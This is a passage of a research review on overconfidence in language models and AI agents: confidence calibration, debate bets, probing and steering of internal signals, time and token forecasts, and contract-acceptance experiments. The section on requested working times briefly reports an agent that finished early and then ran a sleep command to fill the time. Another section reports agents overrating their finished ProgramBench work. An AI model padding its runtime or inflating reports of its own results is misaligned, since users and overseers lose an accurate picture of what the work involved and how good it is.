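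In the other three tasks, participants estimated their score both before and after playing a game. In a drawing game, they named the objects in 20 quick sketches. In a general trivia game, they answered 22 questions about whether a figure was above or below a given number, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last game had 30 questions of the same kind about grades, course ratings and shop prices at an unnamed university, based on unpublished data. Participants did a few practice questions with feedback and predicted their score, then played the main round without feedback and estimated how many answers they had got right. Between 110 and 164 people played each game. There were 30 runs per chatbot in the drawing game and 100 in each trivia game.

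The table gives average scores in the form "predicted before → estimated afterwards (actual)".

| | Drawing game (of 20) | General trivia (of 22) | University trivia (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 → 12.9 (12.4) | 11.2 → 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0 → 16.7 (15.5) |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 → 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1 → 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7 → 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini | 10.0 → 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8 → 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8 → 20.2 (16.7) |
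| Claude Sonnet | did not play | 14.1 → 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9 → 20.3 (19.3) |
| Claude Haiku | did not play | 14.8 → 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0 → 17.5 (14.1) |

Gemini recognised about one sketch in twenty, and afterwards its estimate of its own score was higher than before. The table shows that Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both of its games and Sonnet's in one, although *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's article for Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task.

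People and Haiku lowered their average estimate in every game they played, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time. A habit of always raising or always lowering the estimate looks like learning whenever the first estimate was wrong in the opposite direction. Raising its estimate made Sonnet more accurate in general trivia, where it had started too low, but less accurate in university trivia, where it had started about right. In general trivia, people's first estimate was close, but they lowered it so far that they expected fewer correct answers than guessing would produce.

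The drawing game offers better evidence that people learned. The average gap between a person's estimate and their score, in either direction, fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. Estimates fell by 0.23 on average, and lowering everyone's estimate by that amount could have narrowed the gap by at most 0.23, so people must have adjusted by different amounts. ChatGPT's average gap rose from 1.47 to 3.67.

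In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Oppenheimer attributes the difference to people's feeling of ease or difficulty. Someone who has just played 20 rounds remembers which sketches were obvious and which meant nothing to them, and can revise their estimate accordingly. A chatbot can reread its answers in the conversation, but it may have no comparable record of how hard they were to produce.

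The chatbots did somewhat better at telling their good answers from their bad ones. Participants also rated each answer, and in the drawing game those ratings gave an AUROC of 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, though Gemini's figure rests on only about 28 correct guesses. In general trivia, people scored 0.50 and Sonnet scored 0.65, but people averaged just half a correct answer more than guessing would give, so they had little knowledge for their ratings to reflect.

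If models imitate human confidence, they should be confident on the same items as people even where they succeed on different ones. In the drawing game, people's and ChatGPT's average confidence for each word correlated at 0.88. But their accuracy correlated at 0.87, so both may have been responding to how recognisable the sketches were. General trivia is a better test because people's accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to any model's. Sonnet's confidence still correlated with people's at 0.46, while the correlations for ChatGPT and Haiku were below 0.2 and could have been chance. With only 22 questions, these results are weak evidence of imitation.

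Cash and colleagues also point out that repeated conversations with one chatbot are not independent of each other as different people are, and that they compared ordinary people with models good enough to be released. They used the versions that were free at the time, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Harder questions and assumed roles

People lower their estimates of their own scores on hard quizzes, though not by enough. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that models lower theirs even less. The study gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. In physics, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.0% on the high-school questions to 43.3% on the expert ones, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.206 to 0.434. If all of that error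 was overconfidence, its average stated confidence fell by only six points, from 93% to 87%, while its accuracy fell by 29. The comparison with people is approximate because the human figures come from Moore and Healy's quizzes, whose original questions were not available.

The same study tested whether answering questions affects the model's estimate of its score. In one condition, the model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In another, it only read the ten questions and estimated how many it could answer, and the researchers collected its answers separately. On expert physics, estimating without answering first cut Claude's ECE from 0.650 to 0.167 and GPT-4o's from 0.322 to 0.211.

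Much of this gain came from lower estimates overall. On college biology, where Claude got about nine answers in ten right, the change made its estimates too low and raised its ECE from 0.079 to 0.171. Only GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty noticeably better than before. Claude's and Llama's estimates were lower but still varied fairly little with difficulty.

Xu and colleagues told Llama, Claude and GPT-4o to answer as an expert in the subject, as a layman or as a randomly chosen person. All three models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, but their accuracy barely changed. Llama and Claude also stated lower confidence when playing women than when playing men, though their accuracy differed little. GPT-4o's stated confidence hardly varied between the two.

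These results show that describing the speaker can change a model's stated confidence without changing its ability, as expected if the model is imitating that speaker. They are weaker evidence about a model that has not been given a role. A model asked to speak as a layman may accurately report how likely a layman is to be right but still answer from its own knowledge, so its stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

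### Debates with exactly one winner

All the experiments so far needed an answer key. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, avoided that by asking two models for their chances in a contest that exactly one of them could win. Suppose the two debaters put their chances at a and b. One outcome is 1 and the other is 0, so their average overconfidence is

(a + b − 1) / 2

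whichever side wins. If both state 75%, they are overconfident by an average of 25 points, and nobody has to judge the debate to know it. Over many debates, the average stated chance should be 50%.

Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy questions of the kind used in school championships. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. In each round, both sides could see all speeches from earlier rounds but not their opponent's current one. After each speech, the model privately placed a bet from 0 to 100 to represent its estimated chance of winning.

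The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening to 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 after the closing speech. Average overconfidence grew from about 23 points to 33 while the debaters read more opposing arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a bet of at least 75.

Two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both have reason to expect a win, because each had written a closing speech that the other had not seen. Prasad and Nguyen therefore overstate the case when they call such an outcome mathematically impossible in a single debate. But well-calibrated debaters would also have to be pessimistic together in other debates, so that their confidence averaged 50 overall. It averaged 83.3, so the debaters were not well calibrated.

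A strong model might expect to beat weaker opponents, so the researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When they told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50.0 to 57.1. Most of that increase came between the opening and rebuttal bets.

| Average bet | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
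|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Identical copies | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Identical copies, told 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

The opening bets averaged 50.0 overall but differed between models. OpenAI's o3-mini bet exactly 50 every time, GPT-4o-mini averaged 57.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36.3. The prompt also told models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, which are not quite the same as probabilities. But models that opened at about 50 when told they had a 50% chance of winning were evidently treating the bet as a probability.

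Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. That average is similar to the models', but the debaters' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points against about 8 for the models' opening bets.

The rise in confidence during the debates has at least two possible explanations, which can't be told apart from the bets alone. Each round adds more of the model's own arguments to its context, and it may judge its chances by those arguments and give too little weight to the replies. It may also be continuing a text in which a committed debater grows more certain towards the end.

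### Reading an accuracy signal inside the model

A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to correctness either because the model has no better information or because it has better information that does not reach its written answer. Some researchers ask the model for its confidence, while others infer it from signals the model does not put into words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement about models' self-knowledge to this difference in method.

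A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from the probability it assigns to the same answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models on American medical exam questions. All of them typically stated confidence above 80%, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. The probability they assigned to the letter of their answer was above 80% significantly more often when the answer was correct.

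Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, made a similar comparison with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of cases, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The spread of its probabilities over possible first words had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best of six linear probes reached 0.837.

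A linear probe is a formula that predicts something from a model's internal activity. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds the results:

predicted success = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights that best predict success on questions whose answers they know, then test the formula on new questions. The probe does not change the model. The probe's weights define the direction in the space of possible activations along which the prediction rises fastest.

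Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. They measured how likely a model was to answer a question correctly by having it try 50 times. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with that success rate, even though the prompt asked for an answer without mentioning confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked.

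They then compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_d v_d) / (length of u × length of v)

The value is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The researchers conclude that the model holds good information about its accuracy but does not use it when it states its confidence.

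The right angle is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so the result shows only a lack of alignment. Probes at right angles can even make identical predictions. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine similarity of 0 but agree on every question. Comparing the two probes' predictions on the same questions would show how far the signals differ.

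Miao and Ungar also computed the confidence and accuracy directions by subtracting the average activations for low values from the average for high values. The two directions were weakly aligned when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, but the similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the model did both in the same response. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models gave better estimates on hard questions when they did not have to answer them first. The two results come from different models, but both suggest that working on a problem can make the stated confidence less accurate.

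### Changing the stated number from inside

A probe can show that activity goes along with stated confidence, but not that it produces it. For that, researchers change the activity and see what the model writes. Steering does this by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model generates text:

new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

Miao and Ungar built their steering vector by asking the model each question under 11 instructions, ranging from very cautious to very confident. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for confidence ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. Both averages came from the same question, so its difficulty and topic cancelled out.

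Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 48.1% on trivia questions with no steering. On the same questions, it stated 17.8% with the steering strength α at −0.75 and 87.7% with α at +0.75. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence moved less, from 45.5% to 67.8%. A steering vector built only from mathematics problems also worked on the other kinds of question. The researchers then used a probe to estimate the model's chance of success and steered the model until its stated confidence matched that estimate. They report that this reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers.

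Steering does not show which parts of the network normally produce high confidence ratings. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for these parts in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using factual questions from PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged and had the model rate it again. They concentrated on cases where the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own wrong answer.

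They then estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to its tendency to give high numbers rather than low ones. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of this tendency. Removing the 3,000 most important connections from either model reduced it by 74% to 79% on the two datasets where they tested this. The most important components were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

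Adjusting the ten most important components improved calibration on PopQA as a whole, including questions that had played no part in finding them.

| PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, best steering | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, components overwritten with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, steering at medium strength | 0.063 | 0.146 |

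For Llama, overwriting the components gave the lowest calibration error but not the lowest Brier score. The answers were the same under overwriting and steering, so steering must have kept more of the difference between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones. Overwriting seems to have moved the model towards giving every answer the same confidence, at about its average success rate.

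These models were usually wrong on PopQA, so anything that lowered their confidence ratings would have improved their calibration there. The components may therefore raise confidence for right and wrong answers alike. If so, weakening them on easy questions would make the model underconfident. A similar search in Qwen2.5-7B found the same kind of components, and steering them cut expected calibration error on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

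### Imitation and introspection

Cash and colleagues suggest that models may be repeating the confidence judgements of people in their training text. The evidence from assumed roles fits this best, because confidence changed with the description of the speaker while accuracy did not. But imitation of human text does not easily explain why stated confidence is so high. In Miao and Ungar's tests, the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B stated average confidences of about 19% to 52% without steering. The version trained further to follow instructions stated 87.8%. The tests may not be exactly comparable, but the difference suggests that later training, including rewards for answers that people like, raises confidence beyond the level learned from text.

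For a model to introspect, in a sense that researchers can test, its stated confidence must depend on an internal state that tracks its chance of being right. Some evidence of such a link comes from Kumaran and colleagues (2026), whose work Cacioli describes. They found that models compute a confidence value while producing an answer, store it near the end of the answer and retrieve it when asked. This stored value accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. A model that does this isn't inventing a plausible figure when asked, but the stored value may still be a poor measure of accuracy.

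The accuracy signal that probes detect may not be self-knowledge either. A probe trained on a model's successes could be measuring how hard a question is for models in general. That would fit the earlier finding that Qwen predicted Llama's correctness at least as well as Llama did. A more direct test of introspection would alter the internal accuracy signal while keeping the question the same, and check whether the model's stated confidence changed too.

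The studies of internal activity used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial developers rarely give outsiders the access needed to repeat them on larger models. The stated confidence of some newer models has clearly improved. On Confidence Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 gave percentages that were far more informative than a constant forecast, so a nearly fixed figure of 90% is no longer typical of the strongest models. It is unknown whether their stated confidence now draws on an internal accuracy signal or only on better knowledge of which questions are hard. All of these experiments also used separate questions, short games or debates, in which people and models did comparable work. An agent's estimate of how long a job will take is a better test of whether it is imitating people or using self-knowledge, because its working time can be very different from a person's.

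## Agents' estimates of how long their work will take

A job that takes a programmer a day can take a coding agent ten minutes. An agent that based its forecasts on how long people take would therefore greatly overestimate its own time.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 short tasks would take before doing it. The tasks included debugging, summaries, haikus and programs ranging from "hello world" to a regular-expression engine. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.11 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.60 times. Both models often predicted minutes for answers that took seconds. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually guessed too low, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times. GPT-5's estimates were moderately correlated with the actual times (0.55).

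A model can learn from its training text how long people take to do tasks, and its prompt can include the current time. But the model cannot observe how fast it is producing text or how long it has been doing so. In Garikaparthi's example, the same 200-token answer might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a commercial service or 20 seconds on a home computer. Some providers now sell one model at several speeds, so even a model that had learned its speed in training could be wrong about it in use.

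Changing how much a model reasons has a similar effect. GPT-5's median estimate was 7.78 times the actual time at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.78 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the answers taking longer, which brought the actual times closer to the human-sized estimates. Qwen3-8B's thinking mode produced three to five times as many tokens, but its estimates didn't account for the extra tokens, and the median estimate fell from 0.78 to 0.59 of the actual time.

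Scheduling sometimes requires only knowing which of two tasks will take longer. Models ordered randomly chosen pairs almost perfectly, because one task usually took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 ordered 2 of them correctly, while the other three models each ordered 5 or 6 correctly.

This suggests that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is weak. In four of the pairs, the average times differed by less than a second. Random guessing would produce a score of 2 or lower about 3% of the time, and if four models guessed, at least one would score that low about 12% of the time. The pairs were also chosen to mislead anyone who relies on difficulty, which is usually a reasonable guide to duration.

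### A fixed guess that happened to fit

Most of Garikaparthi's tasks lasted seconds. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) studied agents that work for minutes or hours. They began with ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent gave its forecast in the first line of its output and then did the work.

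| ProgramBench | Average forecast | Average runtime | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 min | 85 min | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 min | 17.5 min | 1% | 0.19 |

Opus and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus's forecasts appear accurate because it happened to run for about that long, but on the tasks it finished in under 25 minutes, they were as far off as GPT-5.5's. A constant probability of success can likewise look calibrated if it happens to be close to the agent's actual success rate.

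The compression exponent in the last column distinguishes a fixed guess from a forecast that responds to the task. It is the slope β in a line fitted to the logarithms of the forecasts and runtimes:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual runtime)

If the exponent β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and if β is 0, every task gets the same forecast. At Opus's value of 0.24, a task ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long. β does not measure accuracy, since forecasts that are always double the runtime also have a β of 1.

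The main AgentTime study used 222 tasks, including exam questions, web research, office work and programming, from 18 existing test sets. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, each company's own software for running its models as agents. Each agent forecast how long it would need for a task in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit.

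| AgentTime | Median forecast | Median runtime | Average ratio of forecast to runtime | Typical miss | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6× | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9× | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | 3.8× | 0.89 |

The averages are geometric means, and the typical miss is the average factor by which a forecast was wrong in either direction. Most forecasts were too long (83% of Sol's, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's). Much of Sol's error is a constant factor, so dividing its forecasts by three should help considerably. A similar correction would barely improve Fable's and Astra's forecasts, which are nearly right on average but often far off on individual tasks.

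The exponents are close to 1, so these agents were not giving the same estimate for every task. They were newer than the models in the ProgramBench study, but their tasks were also far more varied. An agent can predict that a research project will take longer than an exam question without being able to tell which of two programming jobs will take longer. Random variation between runs also lowers the fitted slope, especially when the tasks are all of one kind. The higher exponents therefore don't show that agents have become better at comparing similar jobs.

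That random variation also limits how accurate any forecast can be. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software repairs. On average, a model's most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest run on the same repair.

### Human time and machine time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents simply repeat human durations. In 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by 3%, so the larger differences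 were not a side effect of wording.

The models therefore adjust their estimates for being machines, though Sol, at least, seems to adjust too little. It estimated that it would take about a third as long as a person, but in the main study its estimates for itself were still about three times its actual runtime. If its estimates for people were right, it should have divided them by about nine. This figure is rough because nobody checked the estimates for people and the two sets of tasks were not identical.

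The adjustment also depended on task length. On short tasks, neither model claimed to be faster than a person. On long ones, the claimed advantage grew to roughly tenfold. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of a programming language, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human. This pattern may explain why GPT-5's estimates were so far off on Garikaparthi's tasks, most of which took seconds. In an earlier study of Fable 5 and Sol, forecasts were also closer to the actual time on longer tasks. The exception was OSWorld, where the agent operates a desktop computer through its graphical interface and both models expected a human expert to be faster.

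Even a correct estimate of how long a task would take a person would be a poor guide to how long an agent will take. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use with experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a professional developer, and found only a modest rank correlation (0.32). Of the repairs that experts estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair estimated at over an hour.

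People tend to make the opposite error and expect to finish their own work sooner than they do, a tendency called the planning fallacy that Buehler, Griffin and Ross described in 1994. This difference doesn't show that agents plan more cautiously than people, because an agent may be repeating a human estimate. If a programmer expects a two-week job to take one week, that estimate is too low for the programmer but far too high for an agent that repeats it and finishes in twenty minutes. Agents that expect to be slow can still be overconfident about the result, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their finished ProgramBench work by about 20 percentage points.

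### Too many minutes but too few tokens

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that agents underestimate the resources they will need for a task. They studied budget awareness, an agent's ability to estimate during a task how much more of a resource it needs and whether it can still finish. They first let five models work without a limit on box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to every turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it to either give a range for the amount it still needed or declare the task impossible. The resources were money, storage space and simulated weeks in the warehouse, and tokens in the other three settings.

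In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges were too low more often than too high. The best combination's ranges contained the true amount about half the time. The ability to do a task well was largely separate from the ability to estimate what it would require. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but Sonnet's ranges contained the true amount more often (36.5% against 23.1%).

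The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run when the model first called the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings do not subtract the tokens used to ask for the estimates.

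Training improved judgements of whether a task was still possible more than it improved estimates of amounts. On the box-pushing puzzles, supervised training raised the accuracy of these judgements from 25.5% to about 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Even after further training with rewards, the model's estimated ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

Lin, Wang and colleagues are more likely to have found underestimates because they asked about tokens instead of minutes than because they asked during the work. Their pilot study also found underestimates at the start of a task. Bai and colleagues found that models asked before software repairs underestimated how many tokens they would use, with correlations of at most 0.39 between forecast and actual use. An agent can expect too few tokens and too many minutes if it underestimates how fast it writes. Suppose a job takes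 60,000 tokens at 80 tokens per second, or 12.5 minutes. An agent that expects 40,000 tokens and 40 minutes has underestimated the tokens by a third and overestimated the time more than threefold. Its two forecasts imply a speed of about 17 tokens per second.

People have written a lot about how many hours or weeks work takes, but little about how many tokens an agent needs. In software repairs, most of the tokens come from rereading, because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. This explanation is untested because the studies used different models and tasks and did not compare forecasts of minutes and tokens for the same runs.

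### Estimates made afterwards

Without a clock, the models also misjudged how long finished jobs had taken, although these should be easier to estimate. In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-4o estimated right after answering that it had taken 42 seconds, when the actual time was 8. It also attempted six longer jobs with tools, such as building a web page or refactoring old code. Four of its runs lasted about ten minutes, and it estimated each at roughly half a minute or less.

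The agents in AgentTime usually had better evidence, because the record of a run contains lines such as "Finished in 2.34s" and dates on files and logs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long it had worked, removing more of the evidence at each stage. The answers were almost exact when the agent had a tool that reported elapsed time, and still close when it had only the record and no tools. When the researchers also removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6.

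Most of Sol's and Astra's error in that last condition came from exam questions, which leave little in the record to judge by. Without those questions, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The stripped record also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, so the loss of time cues may not explain the whole change. The remaining cue may have been the record's length. In an earlier study with Claude Code, the number of visible events in a run predicted its duration slightly better than the agent's own report did (correlations of 0.91 and 0.86).

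Timestamps help an agent state how much time has passed, but the agent may still fail to act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) defines temporal blindness as the inability to account for the real time that passes between a user's messages and the agent's actions. An agent that looked up a train's departure time in the morning should check again if the user returns in the evening, but the two messages appear next to each other in the conversation. The researchers built more than 1,800 conversations across 76 scenarios and compared agents' decisions about calling a tool with people's preferences. The agents' decisions did not match those preferences even when the agents received explicit information about the time.

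### What depends on the estimate

An agent that overestimates how long its work will take may choose a quick patch because it expects a thorough fix to take two weeks, or stop to ask whether to continue when the remaining work would take two minutes. However, none of these studies measured whether a wrong forecast changes the approach an agent chooses.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how agents respond to a requested working time. They told each agent to work for a full period, usually between about a minute and eight hours, and tested three different periods per task. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, although the requested time affected it much more on open-ended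 work such as optimisation. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed the results only a little, so most of the difference came from the models.

Astra typically missed by a factor of 1.18 when it had a requested time to meet, and by a factor of 2.9 when it had to forecast its own time. An agent can meet a deadline without knowing how long the task will take by checking a clock, but it has to check early enough. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question, thought for ten minutes before it looked at the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

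An agent could meet the deadline without using the time well. In 14 of 158 classifiable Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. For nearly two thirds of tasks, scores were the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest. But extra time sometimes helped. On one desktop task, Fable stopped at a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for 60.

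Scheduling depends more directly on the forecast. A managing agent with 10 minutes left would turn down a job that it expects to take 15 minutes, even if the job would take only 6. Garikaparthi did not test agents as schedulers, but he advises developers against relying on agents' forecasts for scheduling. He recommends logging how long each type of task has actually taken, reporting elapsed time to the agent and enforcing time limits from outside. Telling the model about its error is less reliable. After GPT-5 learned that it had overestimated one task 4.2-fold, its average estimate on new tasks was 2.3 times the actual time, compared with 13.2 times on the earlier ones. The two sets of tasks were different, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Individual estimates were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

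## Choosing which jobs to take in contract and auction experiments

An agent that can turn down work has to weigh its chance of success against what it would lose by failing. Barkan and colleagues first measured models' estimates alone, then added financial stakes. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench test set. Each model stated its percentage chance of solving each task in one attempt. In a separate conversation, the same model wrote the code, and the researchers checked whether it worked.

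The prompt encouraged caution by warning that the model might have to solve the task later and that a failure after a confident forecast would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most could tell which tasks they would solve better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too, although most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The other two families showed no trend.

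### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine offers of work, one at a time. For each offer, it stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. If the model accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result and its total profit so far. The full history stayed in the conversation, so the model could take its earlier results into account.

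If the true chance of success is p, accepting a contract earns on average

p × $1 + (1 − p) × (−$1) = (2p − 1) dollars

Declining a job earns nothing, so to maximize its average profit, a model should accept whenever its chance of success, p, is above L / (R + L), where R is the payment for a success and L is the loss from a failure. This cut-off is 50% when R and L are equal, and 75% when a success earns $1 and a failure loses $3.

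The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that all their original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine positions, each with a solvable or an unsolvable task, allow 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and every model went through all 512. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that did not fit.) Exactly half the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would break even, as would one that declined everything. In general,

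expected profit per contract = 0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = $0.15 per contract offered. A model that accepts all the solvable contracts and none of the unsolvable ones would earn $0.50.

A model can raise this profit without getting any better at telling tasks apart. Suppose it gives itself a 90% chance of success on 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance on the rest. Every estimate is above 50%, so it accepts everything and earns nothing. If it instead accepts only the tasks it rates at 90%, it earns $0.15 per contract with the same estimates and the same AUROC of 0.65. Recalibration would have the same effect. The model can solve 64% of the tasks it rates at 90% and 33% of those it rates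 at 70%, so the corrected estimates would fall on either side of the 50% cut-off.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in roughly this way. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half the offers, and its profit had risen. Its average stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose slightly, but it hardly changed its estimates or the number of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero.

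The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so a more capable model did not always do better. In several smaller models, AUROC fell with experience. No model brought its average estimate down to 50%, even though half of the contracts were unsolvable.

Sonnet 3.5 profited from accepting only half of the contracts because the ones it stopped accepting were more often unsolvable. A model that accepted half at random would have earned nothing. Sonnet 3.5 may have become more selective partly because the prompt told every model that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and that it should be more careful in future. Other models received the same instructions but did not become more careful.

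Models got feedback only on the contracts they accepted, so an overconfident model could see its failures. Excessive caution is harder to correct, because a model that declines every contract gets no further evidence about its ability.

### Whether the choices fitted the estimates

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on their stated confidence. They grouped the decisions by how much profit or loss the model had made so far and found, for each amount, the confidence cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. The models' choices were therefore roughly rational given their estimates, and their poor results came mostly from those estimates being inflated.

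The cut-offs also show how much a model seems to care about gains and losses. At the cut-off, a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having a profit of w dollars, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The researchers set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 and calculated the other values from these. If a model with no profit yet has a cut-off of 0.7, then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, which gives u(−1) = −2.33. Losing a dollar would lower its utility 2.33 times as much as gaining one would raise it. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, with cut-offs above 50%.

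The researchers count it as further evidence of rationality that u always rose with profit. But their equation guarantees this for any cut-offs between 0 and 1, because it can be rearranged as

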